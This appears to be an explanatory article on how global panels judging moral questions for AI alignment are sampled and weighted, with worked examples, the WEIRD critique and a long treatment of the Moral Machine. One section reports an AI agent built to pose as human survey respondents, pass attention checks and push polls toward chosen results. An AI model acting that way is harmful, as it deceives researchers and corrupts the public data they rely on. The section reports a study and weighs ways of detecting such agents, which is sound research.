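# Global panels for moral judgment: who is sampled, how answers are weighted, and whom the result can speak for

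## What is a moral-judgment panel, and what is it for?

A moral-judgment panel is a group of lay people who judge ethical questions for a research team, public body or company, which then reports or uses their answers as the group's result. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for instance, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible chatbot answers to each of a series of contested requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour. The rankings matched about 80% of the time. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others.

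### Describing, training, authorising

The value of a moral-judgment panel depends on its purpose. The most modest purpose is description, such as estimating what share of a population approves of an act. A thousand people can be enough for this, provided that a person's opinion is unrelated to whether they end up in the sample.

A panel can also supply a training signal, meaning judgments that teach a machine which of its answers to prefer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the 19-country panel's opinions into written criteria for scoring chatbot answers to 986 prompts. They used the scores to compare models, but a developer could use the same kind of score as a reward in training. On average, only about 17 people contributed to the criteria for each prompt. Even a perfectly random sample of 17 people would estimate a percentage only to within 24 points either way.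 If raters were sampled in proportion to population, a group that makes up 2% of the world would supply about one rater for every three prompts. So a developer who wants a good training signal needs many raters per case, cases that resemble those the machine will meet, and far more members of small groups than proportional sampling would supply. Hitzig and colleagues say that their work does not give a perfect picture of what all people want from AI.

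The most ambitious purpose of a panel is to authorise a decision rather than only inform it. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) funded ten teams to test "democratic methods to decide the rules that govern AI systems". The relevant population for this purpose is everyone who will have to live under the rule, whether or not they use the product. Their chances of selection also matter in themselves. A pollster can give members of a small minority ten times the usual chance of selection and correct for it afterwards by weighting the answers, but an assembly that claims a mandate would have to justify the unequal chances to everyone else.

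### Who is in the sample: a worked example

We could ask the ten million adults of an imaginary country whether a doctor may hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient because the family wants it hidden.

| Group | Adults | On the telephone list | Would answer yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City dwellers | 4 million | 4 million | 30% |
| Villagers with a telephone | 4 million | 4 million | 60% |
| Villagers without a telephone | 2 million | none | 90% |
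| Everyone | 10 million | 8 million | 54% |

The ten million adults are the *target population*, everyone whom the result should describe or speak for. The researcher has no list of all ten million, but she has a telephone list. This is her *sampling frame*, the list, map or platform from which she draws panel members.

If a computer picks 400 names from the list at random, every listed adult has a one in 20,000 chance of selection. This is a *probability sample*, in which every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The two million villagers without a telephone are outside the frame, so they have no chance. She could instead send interviewers to the markets to question 160 city dwellers and 240 villagers. This *quota sample* would match the country's split of 40 to 60, but nobody would know a given villager's chance of being selected. The cheapest option would be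 to post the question on a website and count whoever answered, which would give her a *convenience sample*.

She chooses to survey people by telephone. Her list has 200 city dwellers and 200 villagers, of whom 150 city dwellers and 100 villagers answer. The 150 people who don't answer are her *non-response*. Among those who do, 45 city dwellers and 60 villagers say yes. That is 105 out of 250, or 42%, while the true figure is 54%.

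*Weights* correct part of the error. City dwellers gave 60% of the answers but make up 40% of the country, so she multiplies each of their answers by 40/60, or about 0.67, and each village answer by 60/40, or 1.5. The result rises to 48%. It will not rise further, because the villagers in her sample all own telephones, and weighting their answers cannot supply the opinions of neighbours who do not. The quota sample would have the same problem if villagers without telephones seldom came to market.

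### Why a bigger sample may not help

The remaining six points are *bias*, an error that comes from who could get into the sample and who chose to answer. *Sampling error* comes from chance, since another 250 people would have given a slightly different figure. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so collecting a hundred times as many answers cuts it to a tenth but does not reduce the bias.

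With 250 answers, the researcher's usual 95% margin is about 6.5 points either side of 48%, so the interval just includes the true figure of 54%. Collecting 25,000 answers would shrink the margin to about two thirds of a point, and she would be more certain of a wrong estimate because the interval would then exclude the true figure.

Statisticians combine the two errors into the mean squared error, which is the bias squared plus the variance. The variance is the square of the standard error, which is about half the 95% margin. For the small survey, the mean squared error is 6² + 3.3², or about 47, and its square root gives a typical error of 6.8 points. For the survey of 25,000, the typical error is 6.0 points, less than one point lower. *Missing data as data* proposes comparing a survey with the simple random sample of the whole population that would be just as accurate. The survey of 25,000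 is as accurate as a random sample of about 69 people.

Real surveys show the same pattern. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues studied a Facebook-based survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, it overestimated first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among American adults by 17 percentage points, while a carefully sampled survey of about 1,000 people stayed close to the official count. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar contrast from India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37% and one with 2,700 respondents had an average error of 14%. Careful design lowers the risk of bias but does not eliminate it, and even the smaller Indian survey had a sizable error.

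Survey estimates of vaccination can be checked against official records, but no such record could show that a moral-judgment panel was 17 points out. So a critic has to examine how its members came to join and whether that could have favoured one answer. For example, some of the teams that OpenAI funded found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. An online panel on AI may therefore unintentionally select for the opinion it is meant to measure.

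### Baum's three choices

Before any statistical work can begin, someone has to choose the target population, the question and the way to count answers. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, examines these choices in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The paper considers proposals to make AI systems act on the combined ethical views of society, which appeal partly because they seem to spare designers from choosing an ethics themselves. Baum argues that society has many possible combined views, not one, and that designers pick one of them when they make these three choices.

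*Standing* is the choice of whose views count. According to Baum, about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and a panel of adults leaves all of them out. Future generations may vastly outnumber the living and cannot answer a questionnaire. In survey terms, standing determines the target population, and the sampling frame then narrows it, often without anyone deciding that it should.

*Measurement* is the choice of how to find out what each person's view is. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car trained on her driving would learn to speed, while one trained on her answers about how she ought to drive would learn to save fuel. Either method could be said to reveal her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, in which the annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means that people value a later gain above a present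 one, and an infinite rate means that they give the later gain no value. Baum attributes much of the spread to differences in procedure.

*Aggregation* is the choice of how to combine the answers. Suppose three people rank three options, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the last as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle with no overall winner. This is Condorcet's paradox. Asking how strongly people feel can break the cycle, but only if strength of feeling can be compared between people, and some people hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. The result also depends on whether each person or each response is counted equally. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from each exchange rather than from each person, so a vocal minority taught it to be obscene.

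In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish combining the views of several people from weighing several values against each other. They observe that alignment research tends to rely on combining people's views to deal with conflicts of value, often implicitly.

Even if a designer lets a panel settle all this, somebody must still convene the panel, choose its members and decide how they vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum takes this as the general pattern, in which a process can revise its own rules only under the rules it started with.

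Baum's argument is decisive against designers who want to abstain from ethics, but it has less force against those who only want to impose less of their own, which he grants that consulting people can achieve. The three choices also do harm only when they change the result, and Baum himself says that the method of combining people's views is irrelevant where they agree. A fair test of a panel's verdict would be to combine the same answers under several defensible rules and see whether the verdict stays the same. This would not catch every problem, because someone could also manipulate society's values to steer the systems that learn from them, as Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*.

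### The WEIRD critique

Psychologists have long drawn conclusions about humanity from a very narrow group of people. Most research participants come from societies that *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) called WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In leading journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. The paper estimated that a randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

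A narrow sample does little harm if people everywhere are similar in the trait being studied, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues found that WEIRD participants were often near the extremes of that range, including in moral reasoning. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had called the highest level of moral development "post-conventional", meaning that people reason from abstract principles of justice and individual rights. An analysis of studies from 27 countries found such reasoning in every urban Western sample but in none of the small-scale societies. Schooling alone does not explain the gap, since lecturers at Kuwait University scored below the norm for Western adults. Many people outside the West also see the duties of a social role, or protecting the body from degradation, as moral matters, while secular Westerners tend to see them as matters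 of taste or custom.

Some of that gap may come from the scale itself. Kohlberg put reasoning about individual rights at the top, so people who argue well from duty or holiness will score low. The authors also call the comparative evidence limited, take no position on what causes the differences, and expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology. But they argue that nobody can tell which parts are shared and which are local by studying one unusual population. Adding more undergraduates to the sample would not correct its bias.

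The sampling has changed slowly since. Edmond Awad led the Moral Machine, a website that collected judgments on dilemmas for self-driving cars. In *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, Awad (2025) found that 9% of 69 samples in the journal *Psychological Science* in the first three months of 2023 came from non-Western countries, compared with 10% in both 2014 and 2017. In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) found that 67.6% of 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023 came from the West and 1.2% from Africa; the articles did not specify a country for another 13.1%. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* offers some evidence of improvement. It finds that research has come from less WEIRD places, mostly because of publications from China, although Africa and Latin America remain severely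 under-represented. But it counts where studies originate, which is only indirect evidence of who took part.

By these standards, a panel from 19 countries is broad. Yet everyone on OpenAI's panel had to be able to read English, about a third of them lived in the United States, and the company chose the prompts and how to use the answers. A panel can be larger and more varied than almost any sample in the psychology journals and still leave out most of the ways people think about right and wrong. What must be true of a panel's members, questions and way of counting before anyone can justifiably call its answer the world's?

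## Who can be recruited, and who is missed?

Who a panel misses depends on whether its organiser finds people with a map, a machine that dials telephone numbers, a list of addresses or a website. The two million villagers without a telephone, for example, can join only if somebody goes to their villages. Cheaper methods usually miss more people, and often the same ones, such as the poor, the unschooled and speakers of small languages.

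### Going from door to door

Gallup's *The Wellbeing for Planet Earth Foundation* describes a survey of people over 15 in 142 countries between April 2022 and February 2023, with about 1,000 respondents in most of them. Gallup telephoned people where more than about 80% of the population had a phone and interviewed people at home everywhere else. For the home visits, it divided each country by population size or geography and drew clusters of households from each part. In each household, a computer program picked one person at random. Otherwise, interviewers would have spoken mostly to whoever answered the door.

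In-person household interviews exclude the fewest people. Respondents don't need a telephone, an internet connection or the ability to read, because an interviewer asks the questions aloud in the local language. These interviews still miss people who don't live in households, such as prisoners, soldiers in barracks and people who sleep rough. Organisers also often leave out districts that are at war or very hard to reach.

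Face-to-face interviewing is the most expensive way to reach people, because every answer takes an interviewer's time and travel. Interviewing ten neighbours in one village saves most of the travel, but neighbours tend to think alike, so their answers give less information than ten from separate villages. The World Values Survey, which has asked people in about 100 countries about their values since 1981, relies mainly on face-to-face interviews.

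Global surveys sometimes miss a whole country. Gallup did no fieldwork in China in 2022, yet it weighted its results to the world's population and reported that "80% of the global population frequently feels in harmony with others". About one-sixth of the world's people live in China, so this is an estimate for the other five-sixths.

### Calling random numbers

In random-digit dialling, a computer generates telephone numbers and interviewers call them, so they can reach people with unlisted numbers. Anyone with a working phone can be sampled, including people who cannot read, but the method misses people without one. A woman who shares a phone with four relatives is also less likely to be selected than a man with two phones of his own.

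The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) measured attitudes to AI mainly by telephone. Between November 2024 and January 2025, interviewers called about 1,000 people in each of 19 countries, while people in Germany and the United States answered online. "In some cases", the interviewers dialled random digits and filled quotas for age, gender and education. Quotas make the sample match the country on those traits, but a phone sample still includes only people who have a phone, answer it and agree to talk.

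UNDP describes the survey as covering 21 countries and 36 languages and "representing 63% of the world's population". Those countries have about 5.1 billion inhabitants, or about 63% of humanity, so the figure counts everyone who lives there, including infants and people without a phone. The survey had 21,214 respondents. Only 2,038 of them were from India and China, which account for about 35 of the 63 percentage points. By this method, a survey of just those two countries could be described as representing more than a third of the world's population.

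Sampling about 1,000 people in each country suits comparisons between countries, since it gives each country's results a margin of error of about three percentage points. It is less suited to describing the world as a whole. The Comoros, with fewer than a million people, supplied 1,002 respondents and India supplied 1,030, so a Comorian was more than a thousand times as likely to take part as an Indian.

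Telephone interviewers do not have to travel, but they have to keep the conversation short and cannot show pictures, which rules out many moral dilemmas. Telephone surveys are also declining in rich countries. UNDP says it used web panels in Germany and the United States partly because telephone response rates were falling, and partly because of cost and time.

### Inviting people to a standing panel

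An organisation can also recruit people at random once and then question them many times online. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how the center did this for the American part of a 25-country survey on morality. The center draws home addresses at random from a US Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter with a small payment and invites the adult with the next birthday. Most members answer online, and a few speak to an interviewer by telephone. They receive $5 to $20 per survey, with larger sums for groups that are harder to reach. Americans who speak neither English nor Spanish cannot take part, and people in institutions are outside the target population.

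In March 2025, Pew Research Center invited 4,045 panel members to take a survey and 3,605 answered, a response rate of 89%. But everyone invited had already agreed to join a panel and had stayed in it. The cumulative response rate, which also counts people who ignored the original invitation or later dropped out, was 3%.

A low response rate biases an average only if the people who answer differ, on average, from those who don't. The bias equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose people who answer are 10 points more likely to condemn an act than people who don't. The estimate would be 1.1 points too high at a response rate of 89% and 9.7 points too high at 3%. Among people of the same age and education, those who like answering surveys may also judge the act differently from those who don't, and weighting by age and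 education can't remove that difference.

Even at 3%, random recruitment has a clear advantage over an open website because nobody can volunteer for the panel, so people with strong views or an interest in the payment cannot flood it.

### Filling quotas from online volunteers

Most commercial online panels accept volunteers, whom the company invites to surveys until it has filled the client's quotas. This is fast and relatively cheap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) studied what kind of AI regulation people prefer. The panel company Dynata collected answers for the study from 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025.

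The company set quotas for education as well as for age and gender, but it still found few people with little schooling.

| Country | Respondents with low education | Largest weight | Failed the attention check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.7% | 4.2 | 41.5% |
| China | 14.6% | 2.1 | 31.0% |
| Germany | 11.9% | 1.5 | 40.1% |
| India | 5.2% | 17.4 | 52.6% |
| South Africa | 3.8% | 16.4 | 28.5% |
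| United Kingdom | 3.0% | 16.4 | 38.3% |
| United States | 7.3% | 1.9 | 43.5% |

In India, about 107 of the 2,060 respondents had little schooling, and the largest weight made one person count as more than 17. Such weights are sound only if Indians with little schooling who fill in online surveys think like the hundreds of millions who never do. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rises with education, so a panel that reaches too few people with little schooling will tend to overstate that support.

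The main preferences pointed the same way with and without weights, which suggests that their direction doesn't depend on the weighting. This offers less reassurance about people outside the panel, because both analyses used the same respondents.

### Paying crowdworkers

Academic researchers and AI developers often use crowdwork platforms, websites where people do small tasks for money. Each answer costs little; in one recent study, respondents received $1 for a survey that took about eight minutes. To take part, a worker needs a device, an internet connection, a way to receive payment and usually, as on OpenAI's panel, the ability to read English.

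*From WEIRD to GREAT?* examines whether platforms that recruit outside the West can supply usable data by comparing two global platforms, Toloka and Besample, with mainly Western ones. GREAT stands for "Growing, Rural, Eastern, Aspirational, and Transitional". Workers on the global platforms failed attention checks more often than those on Prolific, CloudResearch and Connect, but not more often than those on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). On honesty, reliability and the other measures, they did better than MTurk workers and about as well as, or somewhat worse than, workers on the other three Western platforms.

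Most of the failures on the attention check came from people with relatively weak English, and many who failed still gave valid answers to the rest of the survey. An attention check can therefore act as a hidden language test. Researchers usually delete everyone who fails, which in a global panel would remove some of the people the organiser worked hardest to find.

The attention check in the seven-country survey was a question about where respondents got their news, with an instruction to ignore the question and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Excluding everyone who failed would have removed more than half of the Indian respondents and less than 30% of the South Africans. Lundgren and Tallberg included people who failed the check in their main analysis and found much the same results without them.

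### Offline, unable to read, or afraid to answer

Every online panel, including the Moral Machine's open website and the Global Dialogues surveys on AI, misses people who are not online. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that about 2.2 billion people, or roughly 26% of the world's population, were offline in 2025.

About a quarter of people are offline, which is enough to change most results. Suppose 60% of people online approve of an act. The figure for everyone could then be anywhere from 44%, if nobody offline approves, to 70%, if everybody offline does. A researcher can narrow this range only by interviewing people who are offline or by making an assumption about them. If she assumes that their approval rate is within 20 points of the online rate, the figure for everyone lies between about 55% and 65%.

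Literacy is a separate barrier. UNESCO counts more than 700 million young people and adults who lack basic literacy. They can answer an interviewer but not a written questionnaire, and many others who can read a text message would struggle with a long written dilemma about a doctor's duties.

Even face-to-face surveys often use only a country's largest languages. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) lists the share of interviews in each language for the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. In Nigeria, 55% were in English, 28% in Hausa, 14% in Yoruba and 3% in Igbo, and in the Philippines interviewers used seven languages. But the list gives only Hindi for India and only Urdu for Pakistan, although most people in each country grew up speaking another language. Anyone in India who did not know Hindi, or in Pakistan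 who did not know Urdu, could not have taken part.

In some countries, the government can refuse permission for a survey, remove questions, or leave people too afraid to answer honestly. Vicario and colleagues note, without giving reasons, that interviewers did not ask some questions in certain countries. The questions they studied cover topics such as homosexuality, abortion and political violence.

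Cautious answers are harder to detect in the data than a missing question. When 2,036 people in China rated on a seven-point scale whether AI needs regulation, the standard deviation of their answers, a measure of spread, was 1.0, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 in the survey's other six countries. We can't tell from the spread alone whether the Chinese respondents really agreed with each other more, used the scale differently, or in some cases gave the answer that seemed safest.

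Researchers can protect people with a *list experiment*. They show half the sample four harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and hardly anyone has revealed a personal view. But the method is imprecise. With 1,000 respondents whose counts have a standard deviation of one, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for a direct question. It also doesn't help where the government forbids the question.

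### Is the respondent a person?

Some responses in online panels may also come from AI rather than people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete entire surveys while keeping to an invented age, income and education level. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Its answers were consistent with one another, and it could follow instructions to push a poll towards a chosen result. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person.

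This showed that such fraud is possible but not how common it is, as Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood*. An agent that can pass one survey would still need a convincing account history on a platform that monitors devices and behaviour over time. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

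Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on an early study, funded by Prolific, in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and had not let outsiders test the tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provided a more independent check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people they met in person, then kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. On the survey platforms, the failure rate was 6% at Prolific, 41% among MTurk workers, and between about 9% and 20% at the other five. These figures are rough because each platform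 supplied only 76 to 205 respondents, and because a person who pastes in an answer from elsewhere can also fail.

An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance escaped detection every time, but it cost $6.23 to run and earned only $1. Fraud of that quality loses money for now, but someone who wants to change the result of a panel on AI rules might still pay $6 an answer.

Zhang and colleagues asked all participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 among MTurk workers and 0.86 among people tested in person. When the researchers removed suspicious responses, which may not have come from humans, the MTurk average fell to 1.22. This eliminated most of the apparent moral disagreement between the two groups, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

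Real people can also give unreliable answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question, which suggests that some were using a chatbot. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman traced many apparent bots to people abroad with little English who fill in surveys for money. Their own opinions could be valuable to a global panel, but they give guesses at what an American would say. Strict identity checks would stop them from posing as Americans, but would also exclude people who have no documents or bank account.

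### Can a model answer for the missing?

If some people are too expensive to reach, a language model might predict what they would say. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that models do this better than critics think if researchers ask in the right way. Researchers commonly ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat its varying answers as a sample of people, but this reproduces human disagreement poorly. Asking the model directly what share of people would choose each answer, or how widely their answers would spread, generally works better.

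The evidence from the United States is strong. 727 Americans rated 144 short scenarios from extremely immoral to extremely moral, and their average ratings correlated with those of four models at 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Half of the scenarios were new, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and even for those the lowest correlation was 0.89.

The match was weaker for a survey on family and gender roles in 32 countries. GPT-4.1's predictions of each country's average answer had a correlation of 0.60 with the real averages, and Llama 3.3's had a correlation of 0.50. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions accounted for 36% and 25% of the variation, compared with up to 94% for the American scenarios. The questions and models also differed, so geography may not explain the whole drop.

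A panel needs to show how people differ within a country as well as the country's average. Dillion and colleagues therefore gave Llama the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area of 16,000 real respondents and asked it to answer as each one. Llama's answers had a correlation of 0.28 with the respondents' actual answers. The errors were smallest in Iceland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and largest in South Africa, the Philippines, Thailand, Slovenia and India.

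The models were not consistently more accurate for Western countries. When Llama predicted national averages instead of individuals, it did best on India and South Africa. GPT-4.1 did well on Hungary and badly on Denmark and France. The models' reported confidence was not a reliable guide to their accuracy either. Llama's was somewhat informative, but across the pooled answers of all 32 countries, GPT-4.1 made larger errors on the questions where it reported more confidence.

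Vicario and colleagues found a clearer Western tilt with a different test. They asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the values surveys about whether an act is ever justifiable, using the languages interviewers had used in each country. The answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, they stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery almost everywhere and was generally more tolerant of political violence than the public. Overall, WEIRD and other countries looked more alike in the model's answers than in the surveys.

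This is good evidence that asking a chatbot in Arabic won't reveal what Arabic speakers think, but weaker evidence against simulation in general. Vicario and colleagues tested one small model from 2024 and asked for its own judgment, whereas Dillion and colleagues asked for a prediction of what other people would say. A newer model with a better prompt may well do better.

The harder problem is checking a simulation, which requires real answers. Both teams worked with countries that already had good surveys, which is where a panel needs simulated respondents least. Models also learn mainly from written text, and people who are offline or cannot read have contributed very little of it. A model could have used text about villagers with telephones to predict the answers of their neighbours without them, and estimated 60% when the true figure was 90%.

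A researcher could instead combine simulation with a few real interviews. She might interview 100 of these villagers, use a model to predict their answers and those of thousands of similar people, and then correct all the predictions by the average error for the 100. At best, this reduces the variance of her estimate by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and answers. With a correlation of 0.28, the reduction is about 8%, so her estimate would be about as precise as one from 108 interviews without the model. This probably overstates the gain, because part of the 0.28 comes from differences between questions, which are easier to predict than differences between people.

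Models may be more useful before the interviews begin. GPT-5's guesses about which scenarios would confuse people correlated at 0.81 with how confusing Americans found them. A researcher could therefore use it to find and rewrite unclear questions before paying anyone to travel to the villages.

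## What did the Moral Machine show about volunteer samples?

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere put the Moral Machine, a game about self-driving cars, online in June 2016. It spread by word of mouth rather than through door-to-door interviews. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions, made in ten languages by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

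Moral Machine participants heard of the site, visited it and played, so they are a convenience sample. Awad and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to vary nine factors at once, which allows about 26 million different dilemmas. They thought that testing so many factors on nationally representative samples in hundreds of countries would "verge on impossible".

### Choosing between two crashes

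In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members from a cast of 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes, and they have no option to say that it makes no difference.

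Six of the factors concern who is in the groups: humans or pets, more people or fewer, young or elderly, women or men, fit or large, and high or low social status. A session has 13 dilemmas, two about each of these factors and one that the site generates entirely at random. The other three factors vary at random within the dilemmas: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

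After 13 dilemmas, the site showed visitors how their priorities compared with everyone else's and let them share the result with friends. They could then play again, and made about 17 decisions on average. Seeing other people's priorities could have influenced later answers, but the results were much the same when the team analysed only first sessions. Another section of the site, with older trolley problems, supplied the data for a separate study of 42 countries.

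### Turning choices into effects

The team used conjoint analysis, a method in which several features of an option vary at random so that researchers can estimate how much each one changes people's choices. They calculated each feature's *average marginal component effect*, which is the probability of sparing a group with that feature minus the probability of sparing a group with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the scene.

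Suppose 2,000 dilemmas each require a choice between saving young people and saving elderly people. In half of them the young survive if the car stays on course, and in the other half they survive if it swerves.

| | Visitor spares the young | Visitor spares the elderly |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course saves the young | 775 | 225 |
| Staying on course saves the elderly | 715 | 285 |
| Total | 1,490 | 510 |

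Visitors spare the young 74.5% and the elderly 25.5% of the time, so the effect of age is 49 percentage points, or 0.49. In the same answers, visitors let the car stay on course 775 + 285 = 1,060 times, or 53%, and make it swerve 47% of the time, so the effect of inaction is 0.06. The counts are invented, but Awad and colleagues found these same two effects.

A preference for inaction does not distort the age effect, because doing nothing saves the young as often as the elderly. The site showed some conditions, such as crossings without traffic lights, more often than others, so the team reweighted the answers to make each condition count equally.

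An effect of 0.49 could arise if about three quarters of visitors always spared the young and the rest always spared the elderly, or if every visitor spared the young in about three dilemmas out of four. It does not mean that 49% of people would spare the young. Likewise, an effect near zero could come from a population that doesn't care about a factor or from one that is evenly split over it.

### What visitors chose

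The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Visitors also tended to spare people crossing legally, people of high status, fit people and women. The weakest preferences were for inaction and for sparing pedestrians over passengers. When a character appeared alone, a girl was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared than an adult man or woman, a cat was 16 points less likely, and a criminal was less likely to be spared than a dog.

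With so many answers, the 95% margin of error on the age effect is only about ±0.0016, but that margin does not include any bias from who chose to play.

To compare countries, the team kept the 130 with at least 100 respondents. The samples ranged from 101 people to 448,125, about a fifth of all visitors. For each country the team calculated the nine effects, put them on a common scale and used an algorithm that repeatedly joins the most similar countries or groups of countries. Awad and colleagues identified three clusters:

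- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. The moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally was about equally strong everywhere.

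The rule of 100 respondents is lenient. If 101 people each play one session, they answer 202 dilemmas about age, which gives a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. The position of the smallest countries in the clusters is therefore uncertain, even without considering who volunteered.

### Who played

The team has information on the age, sex, education and income of only about 586,000 visitors, a quarter of the total, because it made the survey optional and added it four months after launch. Of these visitors, 27% were women. Most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college, and all had internet access.

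Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample selected itself, and warn policymakers against treating it as the final word on what societies prefer. They suggest that the sample may be close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early, and in their supplement they treat it as representative of this narrower "population of interest". That might suit a manufacturer who wants to know what early buyers would accept. It is less suitable for deciding whom a car should hit, because that decision also affects pedestrians who have never been online.

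The imbalance between men and women may matter less than it seems. Both sexes tended to spare women, though women did so more strongly. The team also divided visitors by age, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these divisions reversed any of the nine preferences. When every group has the same preference, changing the mix of groups can strengthen or weaken the average preference but not reverse it. This applies only to differences among people who visited the site.

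### Reweighting the American visitors

The team also checked several characteristics together for one country, the United States. It used *post-stratification*, which sorts respondents into cells by their characteristics and weights each cell to match its share of the population.

The researchers divided the Americans who had completed the survey into 300 cells, using six age bands, two sexes, five income levels and five levels of education. They compared these respondents with the 15 million records in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2012–2016. They dropped the 20 cells that had no respondents, which contained less than 4% of the people in the census data. They weighted each of the other 280 cells by its share of the census data divided by its share of the respondents.

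Weighting changed the results little. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and the five strongest effects changed only slightly.

This is good evidence that the surplus of young men does not explain the main American results. It is weaker evidence that Americans in general would have answered the same way, because post-stratification assumes that visitors in a demographic cell resemble the people in that cell who never visited. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption. A 70-year-old woman who plays an online game about driverless cars may be unusual for her age.

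The check cannot show what would happen in the other 129 countries. Awad and colleagues say that they would have to repeat it for each one, and that the data would be hard to get. It also would not work with the smallest samples. If a quarter of 101 visitors completed the survey, about 25 people would be spread over 300 cells. Visitors are also likely to be less typical of their country's population where fewer people are online.

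The team offers another reason to trust the international results. Countries culturally closer to the United States, according to the World Values Survey, also tended to give answers closer to American ones on the Moral Machine, with a correlation of 0.49. Random clicking would not produce this pattern, so the site was measuring real differences between countries. But the correlation depends only on those differences, so it can't detect an error that is the same in every country. If volunteers everywhere favoured sparing the young by 10 points more than their neighbours did, every national figure would be wrong and the correlation would stay the same.

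The bias may also vary from country to country. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing high-status people. Awad and colleagues point out that high-status people are over-represented in their sample, especially in unequal countries, so the pattern may partly reflect who played. Living with inequality might also teach people to value the rich more.

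Even the worldwide averages depend on how many visitors came from each country. Awad and colleagues could have given each country equal weight, which would make Luxembourg count as much as China, or weighted countries by population. They consider each option both justifiable and open to criticism.

### When people could choose equal treatment

Even if the Moral Machine's players had been a perfect random sample of humanity, they would still have had to choose who should die. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this forced choice made people appear to want unequal treatment. A player who thought cars should ignore sex, for instance, had no way to say so.

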